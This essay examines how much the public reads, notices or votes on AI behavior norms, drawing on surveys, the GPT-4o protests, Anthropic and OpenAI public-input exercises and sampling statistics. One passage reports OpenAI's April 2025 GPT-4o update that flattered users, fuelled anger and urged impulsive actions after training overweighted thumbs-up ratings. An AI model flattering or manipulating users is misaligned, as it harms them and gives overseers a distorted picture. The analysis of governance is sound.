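In January 2025, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) at Elon University surveyed a representative sample of 500 American chatbot users. Of these, 21% said they had felt manipulated by a chatbot, and 23% said they had made a significant mistake or bad decision by relying on one. Since 52% of the people screened for the survey used chatbots, each of these groups would be more than a tenth of the adult population. Far fewer people have ever complained publicly about a chatbot.

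There is less evidence on whether people want a say. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, while 43% trusted independent experts and 71% wanted the government to be involved. But the published results don't cover whether respondents want to take part themselves. People can want oversight of AI companies without wanting to do it themselves, and a rationally ignorant person would probably feel this way.

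### Awareness that the norms exist

No published survey appears to have measured how many people know that OpenAI's Model Spec or Claude's constitution exists, let alone how many have read either.

Usage figures suggest that very few people have read Claude's constitution. In three surveys in March and April 2026, the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos found that 3.0% to 4.4% of American adults had used Claude in the past week. Even if all of these users had read the constitution, they would be a small share of adults. Some people who don't use Claude have also read it, but they are probably mostly researchers, journalists and people who work in AI.

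Far more people use ChatGPT, so its usage figures don't limit how many could have read the Model Spec in the same way. OpenAI says the Spec's main audience is people rather than the model, and lists users among its intended readers, but users can chat for years without opening the document.

An awareness survey would need to account for people who claim to recognize things they have never heard of. Caltech researchers asked registered voters which of ten technology companies they had heard of, and added a fictional company to the list to deal with this problem. A survey on behavior norms could also add an invented document to the real ones. If 12% claimed to know the Model Spec and 9% claimed to know the invented document, true awareness might be closer to 3%.

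People can have useful opinions about a model's behavior without knowing about the written rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) found that the people it surveyed largely agreed with the Model Spec. But OpenAI approached them, so this doesn't show that they would have looked for the document themselves.

Many users don't even change settings that are right in front of them. Until August 2025, ChatGPT had a menu that let people switch from the default model, GPT-4o, to slower "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI then released GPT-5, which largely made that choice for them. Chief executive Sam Altman said that the share of free users who used reasoning models on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%. Among Plus subscribers, who pay for the service, it rose from 7% to 24%. Willison (2025) took this as a sign of how few people had used the menu, though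 some users may have had only quick questions that didn't need a slower model.

### What people do with terms of service

Terms of service are a useful comparison because people know they exist but usually skip them. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, had 543 students sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Students could skip the privacy policy with one click but had to open the terms of service. Under those terms, NameDrop would share users' data with the National Security Agency and employers, and would take their first-born child as payment.

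*Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) reports a 2017 repeat of the experiment with 500 paid participants aged 50 or older, in which the terms of service required users to give up a kidney instead of their first-born child.

| | Students | Aged 50 or older |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped the privacy policy | 74% | 78% |
| Average time on the policy, among those who opened it | 73 seconds | 70 seconds |
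| Average time on the terms of service | 51 seconds | 81 seconds |
| Median time on the terms of service | 14 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Accepted the terms of service | 93% | 83% |
| Missed the clauses about the child or kidney | 98% | 99% |

The students' terms would have taken about 16 minutes to read. In 51 seconds, an average reader gets through about 200 words.

The last row may exaggerate how many people missed the clauses. In the second experiment, participants could describe any concerns in their own words, and four mentioned the clause about giving up a kidney. Others may have noticed it, taken it for a joke and said nothing. But even if all 83 people who rejected the terms had noticed the clause, the other 417 accepted terms that included it.

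Participants also claimed to read much more than they did. Participants in the second experiment said they had spent about 12 or 13 minutes on the terms of sites such as Facebook, roughly nine times their average on NameDrop. They may have taken a real site more seriously, but the gap is large enough that an AI company shouldn't rely on users' claims that they would read a draft of its rules.

Skipping the terms is consistent with rational ignorance, but it could also be habit rather than a judgment that reading them isn't worth the effort. The students who felt overloaded with information read less. Obar (2016), summarizing the study for Canada's privacy commissioner, argued that shorter and simpler policies wouldn't be enough, because people see them as a nuisance that delays what they came to do.

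There are several reasons to be careful about applying these results to AI norms:

- NameDrop's terms appeared when people were trying to join. Behavior norms don't get in anyone's way, so they cause less annoyance but are easier to miss.
- The Model Spec has short examples of good and bad answers, which are more interesting than a data-sharing clause.
- Participants could only accept or reject the terms. A vote would give them a little more reason to read.
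- Participants had no real stake in a fictitious site, and presumably nobody expected to lose a kidney.

The experiments may overstate how much people would read, because participants had to open the terms. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a study that tracked more than 48,000 people dealing with real software providers in 2007, in which fewer than 0.2% opened the terms. That rate is probably a better guide to how many chatbot users would open a document they can ignore. If 0.2% of 500 million users opened a draft, that would be a million people. But the people who opened the terms in the software study spent only about 30 seconds on the page.

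### When a model's behavior changes

Users can notice a change in a chatbot's behavior without reading any rules. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o much more sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

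VentureBeat (2025) reports that the complaints came from AI experts and former executives as well as users. Nobody seems to have counted them, so it is unclear how many ordinary users complained or how much they influenced the decision. ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

In Downs's terms, this was "free" information that people picked up while using the product. But it alerted them only to a change, so someone who started using ChatGPT on 26 April might have assumed that chatbots were always that flattering.

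Users' feedback had helped cause the problem. The Decoder (2025) reports that OpenAI had given too much weight in training to "thumbs up" ratings of individual answers. People apparently liked individual flattering answers, but not a chatbot that flattered them constantly. A quick vote on whether ChatGPT should be more encouraging could easily have led to the same mistake.

### Who protested about GPT-4o?

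The largest protest was over the removal of a model. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days, with GPT-5. Users objected so strongly that the company brought GPT-4o back in less than 24 hours, according to Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?*. Willison records that only paying users got it back, and that OpenAI promised plenty of notice before any future removal. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 after two weeks' notice.

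*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts on X from the first nine days of the protest. The posts came from 381 accounts. The ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts, while 55% of accounts posted just once. About 27% of the posts expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks.

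Lai argues that taking away people's choice of model turned private grievances into a protest about rights. The evidence is fairly thin, since a search for explicit language about losing that choice found only 72 posts. The search terms missed some relevant posts, but the protest may have been more about losing a companion than about how OpenAI makes decisions.

A longer study, Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), found more interest in how OpenAI makes decisions. Wu collected 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46% wanted the company to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% wanted access to GPT-4o, and 21% objected to changes in how the model behaved. These percentages are provisional because GPT-4o mini classified the demands and Wu hasn't yet checked its classifications against human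 judgments.

Some protesters clearly cared about more than getting their favorite model back. But they were a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, as a comparison with the 500 million reported in April 2025 shows:

| | Number | Share of 500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures against removing GPT-4o, mid-February 2026 | 21,900 | 0.004% |
| Accounts in Wu's study | 6,270 | 0.001% |
| Signatures against diverting GPT-4o chats to GPT-5 | 513 | 0.0001% |
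| Voters needed to match Facebook's turnout in December 2012 | 331,000 | 0.07% |

The campaign claims over a million posts (#Keep4o Community, 2026), far more than Wu counted, but Wu left out replies and reposts. The number of posts is a poor measure of the number of people involved, since the accounts in Wu's study averaged ten original posts each.

All users may also be the wrong denominator for measuring the petition's turnout, because most of them lost little when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. In announcing the retirement, OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Out of 500 million users, that would be 500,000 people, and the petition's signatures equaled about 4% of that number. The 0.1% figure probably understates GPT-4o's appeal, since only paying users could choose it. But signing was evidently much more common among people whom the retirement affected.

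The protesters don't represent everyone who noticed the change, either. Lin (2025) notes in *Your 5 is Not My 4o* that a large proportion of users praised GPT-5 as more professional and capable. These users had no reason to start a petition.

A less visible change seems to attract much less attention. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whatever model the user had chosen. This is closer to a behavior norm than the removal of a model, and it could affect people at their most vulnerable. Yet the petition against this switching, *Keep GPT-4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, had 513 signatures, while the one against removal had tens of thousands. The gap is only suggestive, because the 513 count is undated and the two petitions had different amounts of publicity.

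### Will users pay more attention?

Most users will probably keep ignoring behavior norms because they see individual answers, not the rules behind them. If a chatbot refuses to discuss a drug dose, the cause could be the AI company's rules, instructions from the business that runs the app, or a mistake. OpenAI says the Model Spec helps people tell whether a behavior is intended, but it only helps those who read it.

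Models are also breaking their written rules less often. In the audit *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, the violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. These rates come from tests rather than everyday chats, but if the trend continues, users will have fewer failures to notice. They could still object when a model follows a bad rule.

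Users can also change much of what they dislike without a vote. The Model Spec separates hard rules, which users can't override, from defaults, which they can. ChatGPT's settings include controls for warmth and enthusiasm, so a user who finds it too cold can probably fix that in a minute, but a vote would take longer and might fail. The hard rules mostly cover crime, physical harm and catastrophic risks, which rarely come up in ordinary chats, so users often have little need to vote on the rules they notice most. But since few people used the old model menu, most probably keep the default settings too, which makes the choice of defaults important even if few people think about it.

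The main argument for expecting attention to grow is that people are using AI more. About 6% of Americans in Anthropic's survey used it daily both at work and in their personal lives. People who rely on a model that much should be quicker to notice when it changes. But these heavy users were less worried than the public about every listed harm and trusted AI companies more. About the same share wanted government involvement (74%, compared with 71% of the public). Many were young early adopters, so people who start using AI because their job requires it may be less forgiving.

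Public incidents could also attract attention. GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026 produced more posts than its removal in August, and the petition grew from over 13,000 signatures on 2 February (PiunikaWeb, 2026) to 21,900 about two weeks later. But this second protest failed despite being larger, which may have taught users that protesting is pointless. This kind of attachment is not limited to ChatGPT. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a "funeral" that about 200 people held in San Francisco for Anthropic's retired Claude 3 models.

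### What this implies for turnout

If attention stays low, turnout in routine votes on behavior norms will stay low too. A ballot inside the app would reach many more people than a petition on another website, but it would need about 15 times as many participants as the GPT-4o petition just to match Facebook's 0.07% turnout.

If incidents drive attention, turnout should rise when a model changes or fails, then drop again. An annual vote would miss most of these peaks, while a vote held during one would draw the people most affected. Suppose a company with 500 million users holds a vote on retiring an old model that 500,000 of them use every day. If 10% of those daily users vote and 0.01% of everyone else does, each group casts about 50,000 votes. Turnout is about 0.02%, and half the votes come from a group that makes up 0.1% of users.

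That might be acceptable in a vote on whether to keep the old model, since those people have the most to lose. It would be harder to defend if the same ballot also covered how chatbots should respond to users in a mental health crisis.

If growing daily use makes people care more about AI rules in general, turnout should rise even in quiet periods and on dull questions, such as whose instructions take priority. A company could test this by putting a similar dull question to a vote every year and recording how many people voted and how many of those voters opened the proposal.

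## Public input exercises on AI behavior, and who took part

Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI have several times asked members of the public how AI models should behave. Most of these exercises drew about as many people as the organizers wanted, but the organizers had usually recruited a fixed number, so this doesn't show that public input on AI avoids the low turnout seen elsewhere. When Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to take part in December 2025, probably less than 1% responded.

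The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organization that gathers public views on technology, worked on two of the 2023 exercises and runs its own series, Global Dialogues.

| Exercise | Who could take part | Recruitment and pay | How many came | Contributions | What they could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (Anthropic and CIP, 2023) | American adults who knew of generative AI | Survey company; pay not stated | 1,002 | About 38 votes each | An experimental model |
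| Risk ranking (CIP and OpenAI, 2023) | Americans | Demographically representative group; pay not stated | 1,000, then six at a meeting | Not stated | Nothing directly; OpenAI agreed to respond |
| Democratic Inputs grants (OpenAI, 2023) | Varied by project | Varied; ten teams got $100,000 each | Varied | Varied | Nothing directly; OpenAI planned to build on the prototypes |
| Collective alignment (OpenAI, 2025) | People in 19 countries who could read English | Recruited; pay not stated | About 1,000 | 5 to 20 prompts each | The Model Spec, if OpenAI agreed |
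| Global Dialogues round on AI agents (CIP) | People around the world | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Nothing directly; findings are public |
| Claude interviews (Anthropic, December 2025) | Everyone with a Claude.ai account | Open invitation; no mention of pay | 80,508 | One interview each | Nothing directly; results inform Anthropic's work |

### Recruited panels

For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained a model on principles that members of the public had written. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the American population in age, gender, income and geography. The researchers screened out people who hadn't read about generative AI or discussed it with anyone, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They thought the filter wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but a model's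 rules can also affect the 42% who hadn't.

Participants used Polis, a website where people agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants had to cast 30 votes before adding another. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfill, such as reporting crimes, which left 275 statements.

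Huang and colleagues reported an average of 34 votes per person, as did Anthropic in its announcement, but 38,252 votes from 1,002 people is about 38 each. Dividing the votes by the 1,127 statements gives 34, so the reported figure may be the average per statement rather than per person.

The researchers divided participants into two groups with different voting patterns and scored each statement by multiplying its estimated approval rates in the two groups. A statement that 90% of each group approved of would score 0.81, while one that 99% of the first group and 50% of the second approved of would score about 0.5, however large the first group was. The researchers added statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution at the time.

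The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it did about as well as the other model on language and math tests and showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested.

Anthropic didn't have to act on these results, and the participants had no way to make it do so. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) points out that the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 doesn't mention the experiment, and claims that it incorporates none of the experiment's lessons. The second point is harder to establish, because Anthropic's staff could have reached some of the same principles on their own.

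OpenAI promised slightly more in the risk-ranking exercise of June 2023, agreeing to be a "committed audience" that would attend a meeting with participants and respond to the findings. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, 1,000 Americans ranked possible endings to a sentence about making AI safe for the public, and could submit their own. They ranked a statement about avoiding overreliance on systems that people don't fully understand highest, and worries about overbearing regulation lowest. Six participants came to the meeting with OpenAI. If CIP invited all 1,000, turnout was 0.6%, but it may have invited only a few.

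OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes the work of ten teams chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants to test methods for collecting public views. Most of the teams had serious difficulty recruiting people with poor internet access. Some found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to be more supportive of model behavior. Many teams also found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next. This is a reason to repeat a consultation, but doing so may tire participants.

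OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment study had some of the same problems. A third of the participants lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and found that participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If "agreed" means preferring the same answer in a pair, random rankings would have agreed 50% of the time.

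The 80% agreement is weaker support for the Spec than it sounds. The ranking model had learned from human preference data, so its rankings might have partly matched people's regardless of the Spec's content. The participants were also recruited online, and may like AI more than most people do. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, where a company would most need to know what the public thinks.

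OpenAI's staff turned the rankings into proposed changes, then adopted some and rejected or postponed others. They were less willing to change rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy, which users can't override. They didn't ask the participants whether the proposed wording matched what they had meant.

Contributions to the Anthropic and OpenAI panels were much more equal than on a forum. Each person in OpenAI's study reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, so the busiest 10% can't have supplied more than 31% of the reviews. If everyone in Anthropic's Polis exercise cast at least 30 votes, the busiest 10% cast at most 29% of them. By comparison, the top 10% of commenters on Naver News wrote half of the comments. The panels were more equal because the organizers set minimums and maximums, but no similar limits applied to how many statements each person could write on Polis.

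The Collective Intelligence Project's (CIP) *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* announces a Global Dialogues round on how far people would trust AI agents to act for them. CIP developed the round with a forum convened by Stanford, Meta, Microsoft and others. The announcement reports that 31.9% of people in Asia trust AI companies, that fewer trust government, and that the reverse is true in Europe. It doesn't give the number of participants or explain how CIP recruited them, so readers can't judge how well the figures represent either continent.

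### Why a full panel isn't evidence of high turnout

If an organizer orders 1,000 participants from a survey company, the company will normally keep contacting people until it has them, whether that takes 5,000 contacts or 100,000. The response rate would be 20% in the first case and 1% in the second, but the organizer would report 1,000 participants in both. Both rates would cover only people who had already signed up to answer surveys. The success of these panels, and of the deliberative forums that Meta has run with Stanford, therefore doesn't show that open votes on AI rules would avoid the low turnout seen at Facebook, in Madrid or in DAOs.

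An open vote could also reverse a panel's conclusions. One of the Democratic Inputs teams found a small group in every session who felt strongly that it was wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, but the majority outvoted them. If such people made up 5% of a platform's users and were 20 times as likely as other users to take part in an open vote, they would cast 51% of the votes and could defeat a restriction that the other 95% supported.

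Recruited panels are still good evidence that ordinary people can produce usable rules and agree on many of them. The same team had participants in the United States develop guidelines on several topics, including the divisive subject of vaccine information. Every guideline had the support of more than 72% of Democrats, of independents and of Republicans. But these participants were recruited, and most chatbot users would have to decide for themselves whether to take part.

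### Anthropic's open invitation

The study behind Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* comes closest to a test of voluntary turnout. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview conducted by Claude. Researchers set the main questions. According to Anthropic's description of the tool, Claude adjusts its follow-up questions to each person's answers and uses their language. The 80,508 people who took part came from 159 countries and spoke 70 languages.

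In its article, Anthropic doesn't say how many people it invited, so we can only estimate the response rate. The political theorist Hélène Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that Claude talks to "tens of millions" of people. The response rate was 0.4% if Anthropic invited 20 million people, and 0.08% if it invited 100 million, counting dormant accounts. It would have exceeded 1% only if there were fewer than about 8 million accounts worldwide.

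The American figures give a rough check on this range. About 23,000 of the interviewees were in North America. Surveys by Epoch AI and Ipsos in March and April 2026 imply that roughly 8 to 12 million American adults used Claude in a given week. If all the North American interviewees were American, they equaled 0.2% to 0.3% of that number. Claude may have had fewer users in December, which would make the rate higher, but many people with accounts would not have opened Claude that week.

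The response rate for Anthropic's interviews was probably similar to Facebook's best turnout, in 2009, and somewhat better than its turnout in 2012. This is fairly impressive, because an interview takes much longer than clicking a button. But people might have enjoyed talking about their hopes and fears more than comparing two versions of a rule. The interviewees also had no decision to make, and Anthropic didn't promise to follow their advice. It says only that the results inform its research and help shape Claude.

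The respondents were not representative of the world's population. North America supplied about 29% of the interviews, while sub-Saharan Africa, with roughly three times as many people, supplied between 2% and 3%. This mostly reflects who uses Claude. Without a breakdown of account holders, we can't tell how much the interviewees differed from other users. Anthropic acknowledges that the interviewees were active users who had found Claude valuable, and that the interview asked about their positive visions before their worries.

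The interviews gathered opinions on AI behavior without requiring anyone to read a constitution. About 27% of interviewees worried about unreliable answers, 11.7% thought AI was too restricted, and 10.8% thought it was too permissive or agreeable. A company can learn from such interviews that two groups of similar size have opposite complaints, but not which group it should side with. Only 14.7% raised any concern about governance, a category that includes gaps in the law and unclear liability as well as too little democratic oversight. Most interviewees evidently didn't see their own lack of a vote as a pressing problem.

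### Landemore's global consultation

In August 2026 Landemore called on AI companies to hold a similar exercise for the whole world. She proposed three tiers:

1. Chatbots ask people what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. Models combine the answers into a draft global constitution within months, including regional breakdowns that show where opinions diverge.
2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct it.
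3. Citizens' assemblies in every country, ideally combined with referendums, feed into a global assembly that can amend or replace the earlier versions.

The result wouldn't be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite.

She argues that the companies have the necessary reach. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, Meta reported about a billion for its assistant, and Google's Gemini had more than 900 million. The companies could therefore put a question to billions of people, but these figures don't show how many would answer. The table applies past response rates to the three platforms. Its last column counts people once for each platform they use, so the true number of people would be lower.

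| Source of the rate | Rate | Participants per billion users | Participants on all three platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, April 2009 | 0.3% | 3 million | 8.7 million |
| Facebook, June 2012 | 0.04% | 380,000 | 1.1 million |
| Facebook, December 2012 | 0.07% | 660,000 | 1.9 million |
| Claude interviews, if Anthropic invited 100 million | 0.08% | 810,000 | 2.3 million |
| Claude interviews, if Anthropic invited 20 million | 0.4% | 4 million | 11.7 million |

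Landemore wants the first tier to produce a statement of what "a large fraction of the world population" wants. Even the highest figure in the table is only about 0.14% of that population. The projections may also be too high, because they assume participation grows in proportion to the number of users, which didn't happen at Facebook.

Several million answers would still help the companies find problems and ideas they hadn't thought of, but a much smaller random sample would better measure how many people hold each opinion.

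Landemore concedes that a draft based on an unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy, but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations built on them and corrected the exclusion. The comparison is only partly convincing. Legislators could end the exclusion of women by changing the law, but her first tier would already invite everyone on the platforms, so there would be no rule to repeal. The later tiers would do more to correct the imbalance, if they happen. Governments and companies might be tempted to stop after the first tier because it would be quick and produce an impressive number of participants.

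She also notes that the models summarizing the answers have their own values. *The Economist* compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's and tended to reflect less moral diversity than exists in the world. If such models wrote the draft, they could misrepresent even the people who took part.

Landemore tells Anthropic that its research has shown the first tier can work and scale. The 2023 experiment showed that researchers can train a model on the public's principles, and the 2025 interviews showed that Claude can interview 80,000 people in a week. But researchers recruited everyone who took part in the 2023 experiment, and the great majority of account holders didn't take part in the 2025 interviews.

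### Would a chatbot get a better response than a ballot?

There are good reasons to expect higher turnout than Facebook's. A chatbot can explain a proposed rule in a couple of minutes, using examples from the user's own work. For the user in the earlier example, this would cut the cost of becoming informed from $5 to 50 cents. That is still more than being informed is worth to her if she cares only about herself. If she also cares about other users, it is worth about $3.70 to her, so she would skip the reading but accept the conversation. This assumes that the conversation taught her as much as the reading would, and that she trusted the company's model to explain the company's rules fairly.

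People may also like being interviewed. Some told Claude about bereavement, war and illness, and Anthropic's researchers hadn't expected so many open and thoughtful answers. An invitation to talk about how AI affects your life is more appealing than one to approve a legal document. This advantage would shrink if the question were dull.

Two of the other supposed advantages of asking through a chatbot look weaker. Facebook's votes also appeared inside a tool that people were already using. Asking in any language should make participation more equal between countries, but language can't be the main obstacle to turnout, since the response rate in mostly English-speaking North America was probably below half a percent.

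The reasons for low turnout in earlier votes would still apply, since one answer among millions has almost no effect and the company would make the final decision. People open a chatbot to get something done, so many will dismiss an invitation to give input as quickly as they do terms of service. A second consultation might draw fewer people than the first, as happened with debates on Madrid's site once it was no longer new. Anthropic can't yet tell us whether this would happen, because it planned to invite only a small subset of users to its next interview study.

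A well-designed consultation would probably get a few times the turnout of Facebook's 2012 votes, but meeting a 30% threshold would require 75 times the highest estimated response rate for the Claude interviews. A company could reduce the uncertainty about turnout with little effort by publishing how many people it invited and how many saw the invitation, started and finished. It could also tell a random half of users that it would adopt whatever the majority chose, then compare response rates between the two halves.

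### Reporting problems as they arise

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose collecting reports of harm rather than opinions on rules. People who think an AI system has harmed them could report it to the company, a regulator or an independent group, which would pool the reports, look for patterns and act when a pattern passed some agreed level. They say they know of no such system in mainstream use for AI, and cite two related proposals from 2025, by Longpre and colleagues and by Gailmard and colleagues.

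Dai and colleagues take as their model the American system for reporting vaccine side effects. A single report of heart inflammation after a vaccination proves little, but an unusual number of reports is a reason to investigate. Analyzing such reports helped researchers establish that the heart inflammation linked to COVID-19 vaccines mostly affected younger men. Dai and colleagues contrast this system with a federal database of complaints about banks. Each complaint goes to the bank concerned, which has to respond, but they know of no case in which patterns in the database led to further enforcement or new laws.

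Low participation does much less harm to a reporting system than to a vote. Suppose a chatbot with 500 million users starts giving dangerous advice to one user in 10,000, and 1% of those 50,000 people report it. The company receives 500 reports. If it normally gets 20 a week on that subject, the problem is obvious, even though only one user in a million has taken part. In a vote, those 500 people would have no noticeable effect. People can also report a problem without studying the rules, and a person who has just had a bad experience has more reason to act than one who receives a ballot.

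But people report only what they notice and dislike, so a user who enjoys his chatbot's flattery may not report it. In the most serious cases that Dai and colleagues discuss, people developed spiritual delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT, and the person affected may be the last to notice a problem. Dai and colleagues would therefore let relatives submit reports too. Groups that rarely complain would still be less visible than groups that often do, and a company running its own reporting system could ignore the results. Reports also can't settle conflicts of values, such as how to weigh complaints about too many refusals against complaints about too few.

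### Constitutions that citizens keep revising

*Living constitutions* by Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) proposes a more demanding arrangement for AI models that a country builds for itself, with Denmark as the example. Citizens would continually propose principles and challenge existing ones. A committee of developers and citizens chosen by lot would make the decisions. When a disagreement persisted, the constitution would include the minority's wording next to the majority's.

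Beltoft and colleagues tested a process for writing an AI constitution on 1,000 simulated citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers. In each of 100 rounds, 2% of the citizens proposed a principle and 5% reviewed existing ones. The process kept out most harmful principles even when 55% of the citizens were trying to insert them. That result depended heavily on the assumption that all the developers were honest. When citizens held every committee seat and at least three quarters of the population was malicious, the constitution typically consisted almost entirely of harmful principles.

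The simulation can't show whether people would keep participating, because the 2% and 5% are fixed assumptions. It also assumes that everyone chosen for the committee serves. If honest citizens lost interest faster than malicious ones, or declined their seats more often, the process would be less secure than the 55% suggests.

Even without malicious citizens, the committee couldn't keep up. It could handle 20 items per round, and by the end an average of 465 were waiting. A real country would produce far more. If Danes submitted proposals at the rate Madrid's residents did between 2015 and 2021, they would write about 9,000 a year, while a committee that handled 20 a week would get through about 1,000. Even if moderators removed three quarters of the proposals, as they did in Collective Constitutional AI, the committee would still have more than twice as many as it could consider. It would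 be overloaded even though only 0.15% of the population had taken part, which is too few to represent the country.

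## Random samples and citizens' assemblies

Organizers who draw participants by lot need a few hundred or a few thousand people to accept an invitation, rather than millions to vote. They can remind invitees, pay them and replace those who refuse. Some self-selection remains because people can still decline, but organizers can measure some of it and correct for it.

Methods that use random samples differ in what participants do after the draw. Survey respondents give the opinions they already hold, usually in a few minutes. Members of a citizens' assembly receive briefing material, question experts and debate the issue before making recommendations. A deliberative poll surveys people before and after a shorter discussion, often over a weekend, to see how their opinions change.

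### What a large self-selected vote is worth

If 1,000 randomly chosen people all answer a yes-or-no question, the result will be within about three percentage points of the population's opinion 19 times out of 20. (The margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or 3.1 points, when opinion is evenly divided.) Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, compares this to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough to judge the flavor of a well-stirred pot of any size.

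Volunteers are a spoonful from an unstirred pot. Meng proved that the gap between the average opinion of the people who took part and that of the whole population is always exactly

*error* = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

- *f* is the share of the population that took part.
- *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures how much opinions vary. For an evenly divided yes-or-no question it is 0.5.
- *ρ* is the correlation, across the whole population, between taking part and holding the opinion. It is zero if supporters and opponents are equally likely to take part.

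Random sampling keeps *ρ* extremely close to zero, and closer still in a larger population. With volunteers, *ρ* depends on who feels like taking part, and nothing makes it shrink as the population grows. To find how many random respondents a group of volunteers is worth, Meng set its squared error equal to that of a random sample, which gives

*effective size* ≈ *f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/*ρ*²

In Facebook's last vote, 668,872 of about a billion users took part, so *f* was about 0.00067. If *ρ* was 0.005, the result was about as accurate as a random sample of 27 people. The typical error would be almost ten points, enough to make an evenly divided population look split 60 to 40.

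Meng took the figure of 0.005 from the 2016 American presidential election. He compared what people in a large survey had said about voting for Donald Trump with the actual result, and found a correlation of about −0.005, meaning that Trump's voters were slightly less likely to report their choice. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, give an estimate about as accurate as one from 400 random respondents.

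Applying the same correlation to Facebook is a big assumption. When so few people take part, *ρ* can't be higher than about 0.026 in an evenly divided population, so 0.005 is a fifth of the maximum. With 1% taking part, 0.005 is only a twentieth of the maximum. The table shows what different values of *ρ* would mean for Facebook's vote if users had been evenly divided.

| How much likelier one side was to vote | Result | *ρ* | Worth in random respondents |
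|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 52% to 48% | 0.001 | 440 |
| 1.5 times | 60% to 40% | 0.005 | 27 |
| 2 times | 67% to 33% | 0.009 | 9 |
| 7 times | 88% to 12% | 0.02 | Fewer than 2 |

The imbalance in the first row is close to that in Meng's election example, and the last row matches the actual vote. But nobody knows what Facebook's users as a whole thought. If 88% of them opposed the change, *ρ* was about zero and the vote was accurate. Meng could calculate *ρ* for the election only because the official result provided the true figure, and no such figure exists for a vote on a platform's rules.

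The calculation also assumes that people voted for what they wanted and that nobody weighted the results. "Worth 27 respondents" describes only the size of the error. Adding a second random sample of 27 people would help because it would probably err by a different amount, perhaps in the other direction, whereas a second open vote would probably attract the same kinds of people and repeat the same mistake.

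Real surveys also fall short of perfect random samples. Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* used two 2026 surveys, each of 500 Colorado adults, with response rates just under 9%. Their margins of error were 6.0 and 6.3 points, compared with 4.4 for a perfect random sample of that size, so each was about as precise as a random sample of 250. Those margins presumably don't cover any difference in opinion between people who responded and people who didn't.

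An assembly is a far less precise measure of opinion than a survey. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) examined ten real panels that had 20 to 170 members, with a median of about 38. A random sample of 38 has a margin of error of 16 percentage points, so if an assembly of that size votes 22 to 16 for a rule, most of the public may still be against it. The case for an assembly therefore has to rest on what its members learn.

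### Why a panel member might read the rules

When a panel of 1,000 people decides a rule by majority vote and is evenly divided, each member has about a 1 in 40 chance of changing the result (0.8/√1,000), compared with 1 in 1,000 in an evenly divided vote the size of Facebook's. For the user in the earlier examples, who would pay $20 to get her preferred rule, this raises the value of a correct vote from 2 cents to 50 cents. But twenty minutes of reading costs her $5 and is worth only about 13 cents to her, so being chosen doesn't give a purely selfish person enough reason to learn.

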